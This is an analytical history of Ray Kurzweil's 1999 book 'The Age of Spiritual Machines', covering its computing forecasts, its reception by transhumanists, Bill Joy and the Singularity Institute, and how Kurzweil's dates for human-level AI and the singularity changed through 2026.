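# The legacy of The Age of Spiritual Machines in singularity thought and AI forecasting

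## What the 1999 book argued and predicted

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* is a book of technological forecasts by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Viking published it in January 1999 with the subtitle *When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence*. Kurzweil claimed that computing power had grown exponentially for a century and would continue to. He predicted that a cheap computer would have the raw capacity of a human brain by about 2020, and that machines would later outdo people at nearly everything. He gave a chapter each to 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Later writers on AI have quoted, scored and disputed those four chapters more than anything else in the book.

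By 1999 Kurzweil had developed a machine that read print aloud to blind people, a music synthesizer, and speech-recognition software that let doctors dictate their reports. He had sold his speech company to the Belgian firm Lernout & Hauspie, and he dictated part of the book using its latest program. Many of the book's forecasts for 2009 (palm-sized reading machines, dictation software, telephones that translate as you talk) describe later versions of technology that Kurzweil or Lernout & Hauspie already sold or were preparing to demonstrate.

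In the prologue, Kurzweil predicted that humans would cease to be the most capable beings on Earth before 2100, then retracted the claim in the next sentence because it depends on what counts as human. He expected people to put computing into their brains and eventually copy their minds into machines, so that by the end of the century there would be no clear line between humans and machines.

### The law of accelerating returns

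Kurzweil based his forecasts on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He wrote: "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up." Time speeds up in the sense that the gap between important events shrinks. He defined order as "information that fits a purpose", so a simpler design can have more order than a complicated one if it does the job better. He applied the law first to life, where the gaps shrank from the billions of years that evolution needed for the earliest cells to the tens of thousands that separate early humans from modern technology. He saw technology as a continuation of evolution, with written records in place of genes.

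Stated that way, the law is hard to test, because order in this sense has no unit and whoever draws the timeline chooses which events are important. The case is much stronger for computers, because their performance can be measured.

The book's argument begins with feedback: computers help engineers design better computers. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By the late 1990s they used workstations that worked out many of the details of the next generation. If capability multiplies by the same factor at regular intervals, it grows exponentially, and if the better tools also shorten the intervals, it grows faster still.

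No single technology can keep improving indefinitely. A skill or device tends to improve slowly, then quickly, and then level off near its limits, following an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil argued that innovation keeps overall progress from levelling off, because a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limits. The first challenger often fails. The cassette tape was expected to replace the vinyl record but did not, because listeners could not jump to the track they wanted. The compact disc later replaced vinyl.

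Moore's law is his main example. Gordon Moore, later chairman of Intel, had noticed in 1965 that transistors on chips were shrinking at a steady rate. In the version Kurzweil preferred, their area halves every two years, so the same money buys twice as many transistors running twice as fast. He expected the shrinking to stop by about 2020, when parts of the transistor would be only a few atoms thick. He thought this would hardly matter, because computing power had been growing since before chips were invented.

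To show this, Kurzweil plotted forty-nine machines built between 1900 and 1998 by price-performance, meaning how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. Five were mechanical, three used relays, eleven vacuum tubes, twelve separate transistors and eighteen integrated circuits. On a scale where each step up is a factor of ten, exponential growth makes a straight line. The points fell close to one but curved slightly upward, which suggests double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows. The doubling time had dropped from about three years at the start of the century to about one at the end. Integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, were thus the fifth technology to continue the trend, and Kurzweil expected a sixth to take over "without missing a beat". He favoured three-dimensional chips over nanotube, optical, DNA and quantum computing.

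In *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* (1999), a review for *Nature*, the mathematician John Casti wrote of the law that "all empirical evidence currently available supports it completely". That is fair to the chart's curve up to 1998. The claim about a sixth technology has much weaker support, because it rests on four earlier handovers and a theory of why they happened.

Kurzweil addressed the objection that exponential trends eventually stop, as when rabbits brought to Australia multiply until they meet a predator or the limits of their surroundings. He answered that technology draws on two unbounded resources, its own accumulated order and the disorder around it, which supplies new options. This argument works better for ideas than for money, energy or factories. He also cited Randy Isaac, IBM's head of basic science, who thought Moore's law was only a set of industry expectations and goals.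 If Isaac was right, the trend lasts as long as companies are willing to pay for it. Kurzweil's best reply is that his chart shows the growth starting decades before there was a chip industry to set goals.

### The brain as a number

To turn the trend into a date for human-level hardware, Kurzweil needed a figure for the brain. He multiplied three estimates:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per connection per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

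That is 20 million billion. The figure assumes that every connection acts as a small calculator and that all of them work at once. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the online science magazine Edge, Kurzweil described the brain as having "a hundred trillion things going on at the same time", which is the product of the first two numbers.

Kurzweil put the most advanced computers of the late 1990s at about a million times simpler than the brain. A million is roughly twenty doublings, so at one doubling a year computers would close the gap by about 2020. He allowed that the million might be off by one or two orders of magnitude, but even a factor of a hundred is fewer than seven doublings and would shift the date by only about seven years. The date depends far more on the doubling time than on the neuron count. At one doubling every two years, the same gap would take forty years to close instead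 of twenty.

### Why hardware was not enough

Kurzweil said that a computer with the brain's capacity would not automatically have the brain's flexibility. It would also need what he called the software of intelligence, meaning how that capacity is organised and what it contains. One way to get this software was to scan a human brain and copy its circuits into a neural computer, a machine that simulates huge numbers of neurons.

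Researchers could use brain scans in two ways. They might study the scans region by region, work out the methods each region uses, and build those methods into machines, or they might copy the whole brain. In *Partisan Review*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that copying would require an understanding of local processes, such as how a connection behaves, but not necessarily of how the whole brain produces thought. He gave the example of a scan of his own brain, recreated in a computer in 2035. Once engineers had the technology working properly, he expected the recreation to act like Ray Kurzweil and claim to be him.

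Kurzweil expected researchers not only to scan the brain but also to train neural networks, in combination with other methods, to understand language, and then to have computers read all the world's literature. In the 2029 chapter, machines have done that reading and appear to pass the Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and try to tell it from a human. Scientists have by then decoded fewer than half of the brain's specialised regions, so the scenario does not depend on a complete map of the brain.

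Software is still the weakest part of the argument. The data on the forty-nine machines cover only hardware. Kurzweil wrote that software lags behind hardware but also improves exponentially, and he conceded that intelligence is harder to quantify than computation. In the talk for Edge, he said that many observers accepted the hardware forecast and that the software was "more controversial". He allowed about ten years for software to catch up, from brain-level hardware around 2019 to machines passing the tests in 2029, but he had no curve from which to derive that figure.

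### The forecasts for four years

Kurzweil wrote the four chapters in the present tense, as if reporting from each year. The table keeps his wording where it is short enough. All prices are in 1999 dollars.

| Year | Computing power | Turing test | Interfaces | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $1,000 buys "about a trillion calculations per second"; supercomputers match the brain's hardware capacity | Computers "still fail the test"; confidence grows that they will pass within one or two decades | Dictation produces most text; keyboards remain; some people use displays in eyeglasses | No figure |
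| 2019 | $4,000 buys roughly one human brain (2 × 10^16 calculations per second) | "Prevalent reports" of passes, but a consensus that no computer has passed a valid test | Speech and gestures; displays in glasses or contact lenses; "keyboards are rare" | "Over one hundred" |
| 2029 | $1,000 buys about 1,000 human brains (2 × 10^19 calculations per second) | Computers "routinely pass apparently valid forms"; controversy persists | Implants in eyes and ears; direct neural pathways to the brain | "Around 120 years" |
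| 2099 | About 10^55 calculations per second in total, leaving out quantum computing | No forecast; machine-based intelligences "claim to be human" | Most minds have no fixed hardware and take on virtual or physical bodies at will | "No longer a viable term" for intelligent beings |

The book prices a brain's worth of computing in 2019 at $1,000 in the table of contents but $4,000 in the chapter itself. The difference is only two doublings, or less than two years of progress at the pace the book's figures imply. By those figures, the computing that $1,000 buys rises about 5,000-fold between 2009 and 2019 and about 4,000-fold in the next decade. Both increases work out to a doubling roughly every ten months, a little faster than the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported for the late 1990s.

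The chapters' predictions extend well beyond computing. By 2009 "intelligent roads" steer cars on long trips. By 2019 people are starting to have automated companions, teachers and lovers, and by 2029 machines claim to be conscious and most people believe them. Much of the wording is loose, with phrases such as "emerging" and "controversy persists", which later made the predictions hard to score. Each chapter also ends with a conversation between Kurzweil and Molly, an invented reader who lives through the century and sometimes corrects the main text. In 2009 she complains that the translating telephones are "constantly screwing up", so a scorer could conclude that the book predicted good translating telephones or bad ones, depending on the page. The 2099 total in the table also comes from Molly.

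Kurzweil acknowledged that the path was dangerous. He quoted several paragraphs from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, on how people might come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. In Kurzweil's scenario for 2029, people similarly realise that they can no longer disengage from machine intelligence, and nobody resists effectively. He worried more about engineered viruses and microscopic self-replicating robots. He gave a planet at this stage a "better than even chance" of getting through and thought the gains worth the risk, though he called this a belief that he could not easily demonstrate.

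### Moravec, and the older idea of a singularity

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made similar predictions in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, published at almost the same time. Casti reviewed the two books together and found that Moravec "draws essentially the same conclusions". Both men expected machines to overtake people around the middle of the 21st century, and both expected people to upload themselves into machines. Moravec wrote more about the evolution of robots and saw intelligent machines as humanity's children, whom we should want to outdo us, while Kurzweil focused on implants and merging with machines. Kurzweil listed Moravec and David Waltz of the Japanese electronics company NEC among those who noticed in the 1980s that the growth of computing had begun before the chip was invented.

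The idea of a technological singularity is older still. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, spoke of ever faster technical progress approaching a "singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described a different mechanism, an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" the usual name in a 1993 essay. He used it to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He thought earlier ways of predicting the future would fail beyond that point. Such ideas appealed to transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits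 such as ageing and bounded intelligence.

Kurzweil's book overlaps with all three. It shares von Neumann's theme of accelerating change, and its expectation that technology will eventually take charge of its own progress is close to Good's. But in the prologue, the chapter on the law, the four forecast chapters and the epilogue, Kurzweil did not use "singularity" in Vinge's sense. Where the word appears there, it means the point from which the Universe began. He also extended his forecast seventy years past the arrival of human-level machines, which Vinge thought impossible, and included details such as the virtual hamburger Molly has for lunch in 2099. He later used Vinge's term in the title of the Edge talk and then in that of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Two admirers have since added an opening page about standing at the "Event Horizon of the Singularity" to a scan of the 1999 book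 that circulates online, followed by a link to the Singularity Institute, a research organisation founded in 2000.

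## The book and the singularity movement, 1999 to 2012

The dates make it unlikely that Kurzweil's books started the organisations devoted to the singularity, though people who first met the idea in those books could easily assume so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI and the central figure in the early organisations, wrote the essay "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen, more than two years before *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out. The table lists the founding dates given in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* alongside the main events in the book's reception.

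| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 1996 | Yudkowsky writes "Staring into the Singularity" |
| January 1999 | Viking publishes *The Age of Spiritual Machines* |
| 11 March 1999 | Yudkowsky's Singularitarian mailing list opens |
| 1 January 2000 | Yudkowsky publishes "The Singularitarian Principles" |
| 6 February 2000 | First message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and its risks |
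| April 2000 | *Wired* publishes Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"; Stanford holds a symposium on "spiritual robots" |
| 27 July 2000 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute |
| 22 February 2001 | Kurzweil launches KurzweilAI.net |

The ideas were already circulating among the Extropians, a transhumanist group with a busy mailing list. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records a two-week debate about Vinge's singularity that the economist Robin Hanson ran there in September 1998, with thirteen invited commentators and replies from Vinge. Yudkowsky had been reading the list since at least November 1996, when the Extropians discussed contacting a man who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*. Nobody else did, and Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, wrote to him directly, complaining that "the concept of actually DOING something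 is apparently foreign to these people".

The book could still have influenced the Singularitarian list, which opened two months after publication, but Yudkowsky's own account of the idea suggests a different source. In March 2000 *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, printed his letter on what "singularity" meant, which he reposted to a mailing list (Yudkowsky, 2001). In it he traced the word to Vinge and did not mention Kurzweil. He insisted that it meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and complained that people now used it for steep graphs of processing power.

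### What transhumanists made of the book

The Extropians found little in the book that was new to them. When *Forbes* interviewed Kurzweil before publication, Hal Finney (1998), a programmer on the list, thought the ideas were very similar to Moravec's. He was struck by where they had appeared, writing, "It's amazing to see these ideas beginning to enter the mainstream."

On 20 January 1999 Kurzweil promoted the book at Stacey's, a San Francisco bookshop. Mike Linksvayer (1999) told the list that Kurzweil had spoken of "the usual stuff (superintelligences, uploading, nanotech)". Linksvayer thought the talk reasonable and recommended the book to newcomers, though he probably wouldn't read it himself. Max More (1999), president of the Extropy Institute, had just finished the book and recommended it highly for its treatment of computing. He added that a couple of years earlier Moravec had shown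 him the same point about accelerating growth in a graph.

Damien Sullivan, posting as phoenix (1999), also attended the talk and was less persuaded. Kurzweil claimed that computing power had doubled 32 times in the past century and now expected it to double every year. At that rate it would double about fifty more times by 2050, a 10^15-fold increase for the same money. Sullivan noted that nobody had asked about the rising cost of chip factories, and that some people near him looked amused and disbelieving.

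The best direct evidence of what Kurzweil added comes from Jim Fehlinger (2001), in *Kurzweil has street cred, it seems*. Fehlinger had been trying for years to interest his friends in the singularity. Early in 1999 he bought copies of Kurzweil's and Moravec's books to lend out and got "tepid responses at best". He had no success with Yudkowsky's web essays, which he had loved since finding them in 1997. In February 2001 he sent round an online essay in which Kurzweil previewed his next book. It won over a friend who had ignored all his earlier material, but who had once operated Kurzweil's early text-reading machines and already respected him.

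This account covers only one man's circle, and the essay succeeded where the 1999 book had failed. But it fits Finney and Linksvayer's observation that Kurzweil could reach people whom the transhumanists could not. Another Extropian, Michael LaTorra (2000), attributed the book's good sales to Kurzweil's light touch, and thought this was also why many scientists objected to it. Max More also gave Kurzweil some credit for clarifying the ideas for transhumanists themselves. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil 2002), he listed Kurzweil as the most recent of the writers who had developed his thinking, after Moravec, Minsky and Vinge.

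The essay that won over Fehlinger's friend appeared on KurzweilAI.net, which Kurzweil launched at the TED11 conference in Monterey, California. His company's press release, *KurzweilAI.Net Showcases Leading Visionaries, Features Ramona* (2001), described a site for "the educated lay public" with the singularity as a major focus. Ramona was an animated hostess who answered typed questions. Michael Butler (2001) told the Extropians that he found her fidgety and that similar characters looked creepy when they dropped their smiles. Finney called the essay "pretty good", and J. R. Molloy (2001) reposted it to the list in case it disappeared from the web.

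Kurzweil credited von Neumann, Good and Vinge in the essay, and he also used the site to publish other people in the field. Five days after the launch, it published John Smart's *What is the Singularity?* (2001), an introduction with links to related sites. In May it published "What is Friendly AI?", a short paper from the Singularity Institute about building AI that would be benevolent towards people. The Institute was less than a year old, and Kurzweil's site gave it readers it would have struggled to find alone.

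### Bill Joy and the Stanford symposium

The book drew its widest attention through Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, whom it alarmed. Kurzweil met Joy in a bar at Lake Tahoe in September 1998, just after debating machine consciousness with the philosopher John Searle. As Kurzweil recalled in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he gave Joy a preliminary manuscript and tried to explain the debate, but Joy was more interested in the dangers the manuscript described. Joy then asked friends in science and technology whether the forecasts were credible, and was dismayed by how many thought they were.

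Joy's answer to Kurzweil, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", was the cover story of *Wired* in April 2000. Joy quoted the same Kaczynski passage that Kurzweil had quoted. He largely accepted Kurzweil's forecasts for genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and concluded that people should "limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", which he called relinquishment.

Many readers thought Joy wanted to ban whole fields of research, but he later told Kurzweil that he had never meant this. He favoured narrower measures, such as prohibiting self-replicating nanotechnology and keeping the gene sequences of pathogens off the internet. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, published a report of a later talk in which he again denied seeking a ban. The misreading is understandable, since he had proposed in *Wired* to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of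 knowledge.

Kurzweil cited a *New York Times* estimate that about ten thousand articles discussed Joy's essay. Organisers began to invite the two men together, Joy as the pessimist and Kurzweil as the optimist. Kurzweil found that he spent most of his time defending Joy, because audiences doubted that the dangerous technologies were feasible. The debate also reached Germany. Felix Stalder (2000), in *The Age of Spiritual Machines (Review)*, thought it sad that this was the book that got the culture pages of German newspapers to cover technology.

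That same April the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", a title taken from the book. He invited nobody who thought intelligence requires a biological brain, so the panel argued mainly about speed and danger. Kurzweil and Moravec expected human-level machines within decades. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, thought researchers understood intelligence too poorly for that. He compared the problem to fusion power, which had received billions of dollars over five decades without a good enough theory. He also asked Kurzweil why he believed software improves exponentially, and Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Joy argued for relinquishment, while Moravec and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle opposed him.

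In interviews many years later, Kurzweil recalled that Stanford had called a conference of AI experts to discuss his 2029 date, and that most of them accepted the prediction but expected it to take about a hundred years. Hofstadter's symposium best fits this description, but it was a public panel of eight speakers, several of them from outside AI, and included no poll of experts. Holland's doubts there broadly match Kurzweil's memory. So does a reply in Edge's *The Reality Club* from John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who said that human-level AI might take five years or 500.

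The consensus on a hundred years is harder to trace. Kurzweil did report that figure at the time, but for self-replicating nanotechnology. In the essay that Molloy reposted, a Nobel laureate on a panel says the technology is a century away. Kurzweil may have confused the two disputes.

### Predicting the singularity or steering it

Joy wanted to hold some technologies back, while Yudkowsky wanted to build the first smarter-than-human AI and make sure it was benevolent. Yudkowsky came to think that Kurzweil had no interest in influencing events.

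On 11 June 2002 Kurzweil and Vinge answered questions in an online chat, published as *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002). A programmer asked how to help with research leading to the singularity. Kurzweil replied that it would emerge from thousands of smaller advances and that there was "no single Singularity study". Yudkowsky asked how Kurzweil could expect superintelligent AI in 2029 but no tear in "the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. Kurzweil said that the first machines to pass the Turing test would not change history immediately and would first have to multiply, improve and combine with nanotechnology.

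Four days later, in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the SL4 list that whenever he raised the possibility of influencing the singularity, Kurzweil responded with "blank incomprehension". He thought this was because Kurzweil's aim in arguing was to convince audiences that the singularity will happen. Any call to action would seem to weaken that case, since it implies that the outcome depends on what people do and that the singularity might not happen. Yudkowsky explained Kurzweil's attachment to copying the brain in the same way, arguing that a general theory of intelligence might produce AI sooner but is harder to defend on television.

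He still thought Kurzweil was probably a net benefit, because people who liked his milder version might search for the word and find the Singularity Institute. But he could not in good conscience spread a model he thought wrong. He said he would reconsider his view of Kurzweil's altruism if Kurzweil urged students to enter relevant professions or funded brain-modelling research.

Kurzweil had addressed part of this complaint four months earlier, in his exchange with More. More worried about "Passive Singularitarians", who wait for others to deliver the singularity as a kind of salvation. Kurzweil also disliked this passivity, because technology could go badly wrong, but he called halting progress "essentially impossible". He repeated both points in 2005. He wrote that even two world wars had not slowed the trends, yet small delays in new technology could condemn millions of people to suffering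 and death. On this view, people can change how much good or harm technology does but can hardly change its overall pace.

Yudkowsky was therefore wrong that Kurzweil left no role for action, but right that Kurzweil had little use for a project like the Institute's, in which a small team decides how the singularity turns out. Kurzweil defined a Singularitarian as "someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on its meaning" for their own life, whereas Yudkowsky expected Singularitarians to help bring it about.

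### Moore's law after human-level AI

The two men also disagreed about what happens once machines can do research. In "Three Major Singularity Schools", Yudkowsky (2007) divided the field into three views. He placed Kurzweil in "Accelerating Change", which in its strong form holds that technology follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. "Event Horizon" was his name for Vinge's view that the future becomes unpredictable, and he put himself and Good under "Intelligence Explosion". He thought that the moderate versions supported one another but the strong versions conflicted. Extending Moore's law past smarter-than-human AI to make predictions for 2099, as Kurzweil had, contradicts both of the other schools.

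His reason was that human engineers set the pace of Moore's law. In the letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Yudkowsky had asked what would happen if computing speeds double every two years and AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

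Taken literally, this speculation fits infinitely many doublings into four years. Yudkowsky called it half-serious, and in the 2007 essay he expected physical limits to stop the process eventually.

Kurzweil's own model, which he set out in the exchange with More, also lets computers speed up research. In simplified form, computing power V is proportional to knowledge W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

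V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dV/dt = abV.

The solution is exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil added an effect to match the upward curve in his data, but the growth rate still never becomes infinite. Without that effect, each doubling takes twice as much computing work as the one before, and computers that are twice as powerful finish it in the same time. In Yudkowsky's series, every doubling takes the same amount of work, so faster computers finish it sooner. The two models differ in how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Kurzweil's chart cannot settle which is right, because people rather than computers did nearly all the research behind the machines it shows.

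In 2005 Kurzweil accepted the argument for runaway AI and disputed only its timing. He argued that a hundred people from a shopping mall, asked to improve human intelligence, would not get far even if they could think faster. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, and a machine equal to a million of them would bring rapid acceleration. He considered a machine that passes the Turing test closer to the people from the mall, so he expected a period of consolidation in the 2030s and the singularity in the mid-2040s.

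This is a fair answer to the claim that human-level AI must take off at once, but it defends a gap of some fifteen years less well, because Kurzweil also argued that machines can share what they learn. If so, only one machine has to become a good engineer before the rest can copy its skills.

### The Summit, the university and the change of name

The two sides worked together despite these disagreements. Kurzweil advised the Institute and later served as a director. Tyler Emerson became the Institute's executive director in 2004, and by early 2006 the Institute had won the support of the investor Peter Thiel, who matched $100,000 in donations and joined its advisory board.

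The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford on 13 May 2006. A Fight Aging! post, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, called the Institute the main force behind it. Emerson wrote in to say that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program was organising the event, with the Institute, KurzweilAI.net and the Stanford Transhumanist Association as co-sponsors. Its publicity defined the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that human life is "irreversibly transformed", wording that comes from Kurzweil's 2005 book. Yudkowsky, whose Institute co-sponsored the event, had insisted on Vinge's meaning six years earlier.

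Readers of the blog post also argued about what the Institute wanted. One quoted a page from its website that described the singularity as "something that we can actually go out and do" and the Institute's mission as speeding it up. Emerson replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date. He said the Institute was no longer confident that an intelligence explosion would turn out well, and that it aimed to find out whether Friendly AI was possible and, if so, to build it. The Institute had moved away from its early enthusiasm, and by 2006 its leaders were considerably more worried than Kurzweil.

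The Summit ran every year until 2012. In February 2009 the *Financial Times* reported that Google and NASA were backing Singularity University, a new school headed by Kurzweil that would teach biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The next day Aleksei Riikonen (2009) posted the article to SL4 and asked whether anyone there knew more. The two circles did overlap, though. Lifeboat Foundation's *Singularity University* (2009) lists Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was then the Institute's director of research, among the faculty and advisers.

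Singularity University announced on 6 December 2012 that it had acquired the Summit. Timelines quotes Joshua Fox, who supported the sale and thought the Summit had always been "more SU-like than SI-like". On 30 January 2013 the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and that April it said it would do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematical research into Friendly AI. Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its original form, but by August 2013 it was running singularity.org, which had been the Institute's web address a year earlier.

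## How Kurzweil's dates changed between 1999 and 2026

Kurzweil has barely changed his two best-known dates. Since 1999 he has expected machines to pass the Turing test by 2029, and since 2005 he has put the singularity at 2045. But computing power equal to a human brain's still costs more than he expected, and he has moved his forecast for life-extending medical advances from the 2010s to the 2030s.

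In his web essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil fitted a formula to the trend in the 1999 book. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test before the end of 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave a date for the singularity and a trend for software as well as hardware. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) added two decades of evidence, much of it from recent AI.

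| Work | Brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 | Human-level AI | The singularity | Life extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 book | 2019 (but $4,000 in the chapter itself) | Machines routinely pass apparently valid Turing tests in 2029 | No date | Life expectancy over 100 in 2019, about 120 in 2029 |
| 2001 essay and 2002 wager | About 2023 by the formula, "around 2020" in the text | A Turing test pass by the end of 2029 | Growth appears infinite in the first half of the century | Not part of the formula or the wager |
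| 2005 book and Kurzweil's Q&A on it | 2020, with the brain estimate halved to 10^16 | A Turing test pass by the end of the 2020s | 2045 | Ageing slows dramatically in the 2010s; radical extension follows in the 2020s |
| 2024 book | No new date; a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005 | A Turing test pass by 2029 | About 2045 | Medicine outpaces ageing for some people about 2030 |
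| 2026 interviews | None reported | About 2029 | 2045 | Medicine outpaces ageing about 2032 |

### The 2001 formula

The formula describes the forty-nine machines on Kurzweil's chart and then runs on into the future:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 the inner power equals 1, so the formula gives 10^−5 calculations per second, or roughly one a day. It gives 10^9.4 (about 2.5 billion) for 2000, about 10^16 for 2023 and about 10^17 for 2026. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

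A tenfold error in the brain estimate would hardly change the date. The curve reaches Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 late in 2023 and ten times that figure about three years later, in 2026.

Kurzweil also tried to derive the curve from the feedback model that he set out again in his exchange with More. To turn its ordinary exponential growth into something faster, he added spending on computers, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. In simplified notation, with V for computing power per dollar and W for knowledge:

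V = aW, N = e^(ct) and dW/dt = bNV.

The last line of his written derivation has the form V = A × (B^(Ct))^(Dt). Kurzweil called this a double exponential, but it simplifies to A × B^(CDt²), in which the exponent grows only with the square of time. He seems to have made a mistake in solving the equations, because his assumptions do lead to a double exponential:

V = V₀ × e^((ab/c)(e^(ct) − 1)).

The growth rate rises by the same amount every year in the squared version, but by the same percentage in a true double exponential. The fitted formula is a true double exponential, so the slip does not affect the dates he calculated from it. In the model, however, the acceleration depends on spending on computers continuing to grow exponentially.

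### Hardware in 2026

The gap between real machines and 10^17 depends on how many bits a chip uses to store each number. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card launched at $999 in January 2025, performs about 5.6 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Nvidia rates it at 1.8 × 10^15 on 4-bit numbers, but that figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The card therefore falls short of the formula's value for 2026 by a factor of about 2,000 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 60 in 4-bit.

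The 4-bit comparison is fairer to Kurzweil because, for the years after 2000, he assumed the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than the conventional kind. Even on that basis, matching his 1999 estimate of the brain's computing power would take about eleven of these cards. In his Q&A on the 2005 book, Kurzweil said that some estimates of the brain's computing power were a hundred times lower than his 10^16. If those are right, one card is more than enough.

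Kurzweil's later figures support the same conclusion as the graphics card. In the 2024 book, he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. These figures are consistent with each other, but the 2001 formula predicted an increase of about 220,000-fold from 2005 to 2023. Computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially, but the doubling time lengthened, whereas the formula predicted it would shorten. Kurzweil nonetheless wrote in the book's introduction that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

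### What the 2005 book added

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil tried to answer the complaint that a timeline of evolution depends on who chooses the events. He combined fifteen lists of major events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The gaps between events still shrank towards the present. The physicist Theodore Modis merged the lists into twenty-eight milestones and got the same pattern. This rules out Kurzweil's own taste as the cause, but the pattern could still arise because people record recent events in more detail than ancient ones.

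The more important addition was a trend for software, which the 1999 book lacked. Kurzweil wrote that brain-scanning resolution was doubling every year. Researchers had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected effective models of all of them by the mid-2020s, in time for human-level AI in 2029. The research group AI Impacts objected in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) that he never compared the speed of this progress with that of hardware or converted it into years, so nobody could tell whether the software would arrive in time.

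Software did advance quickly, but mostly without the help of brain scans. Kurzweil's leading examples in 2024 were GPT-4 and Gemini, language models that learned from enormous quantities of text. That is closer to his other suggestion, made in both 1999 and 2001, that computers would learn by reading the world's literature. In the 2001 essay he expected machines to be able to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s. The date was somewhat early, but this forecast described the method better than the brain-scanning one did.

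### Where 2045 comes from

The date of the singularity rests on a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts reconstructed from the 2005 book. Kurzweil put the capacity of all living human brains at 10^26 calculations per second. He expected the world to be spending $10^12 a year on computation by 2030, and $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. A year's spending would then buy

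(10^12 ÷ 10^3) × 10^26 = 10^35 calculations per second,

which is a billion times the capacity of humanity. Kurzweil thought that adding this much in one year would transform human capability profoundly enough to count as the singularity.

Kurzweil's threshold of a billion times human capacity is hard to justify. By the same method, the computers produced in a single year of the early 2030s would already match all human brains, but he judged that this would not be a big enough change. AI Impacts found no clear reason why earlier events like this would not be disruptive too. With a threshold of a million times human capacity, the 2001 formula would put the date about seven years earlier. The calculation also compares one year's production of computers with all existing brains, but this matters little if computers last only a few years.

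The required growth rate is a bigger problem. The reconstruction implies that in the early 2030s $1,000 buys between 10^17 and 10^20 calculations per second. To reach 10^26 by 2045, price-performance would then have to double every five to eight months. At the sixteen-month pace Kurzweil reported in 2024, $1,000 would not buy that much computation until the late 2050s, even from the higher starting point.

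Kurzweil kept the 2045 date but changed what he expected to happen then. In the Q&A on the 2005 book, he predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In a 2017 statement quoted in Recurrent Ventures' *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he said people would multiply their own effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. By 2024 he expected a "millions-fold" increase from connecting the brain's outer layers to computers in the cloud. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, that he still expected a millionfold gain by 2045. His forecast no longer follows from the 2005 calculation, because the expected gain shrank a thousandfold while the date stayed the same.

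Kurzweil now talks more about humans merging with machines than about computing totals. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he called intelligent machines "a way of us expanding who we are" and said the expansion would be exponential, but gave no year for it. Fortune listed him as an adviser to Subsense, a company working on brain–computer interfaces.

### Longer lives and nanotechnology

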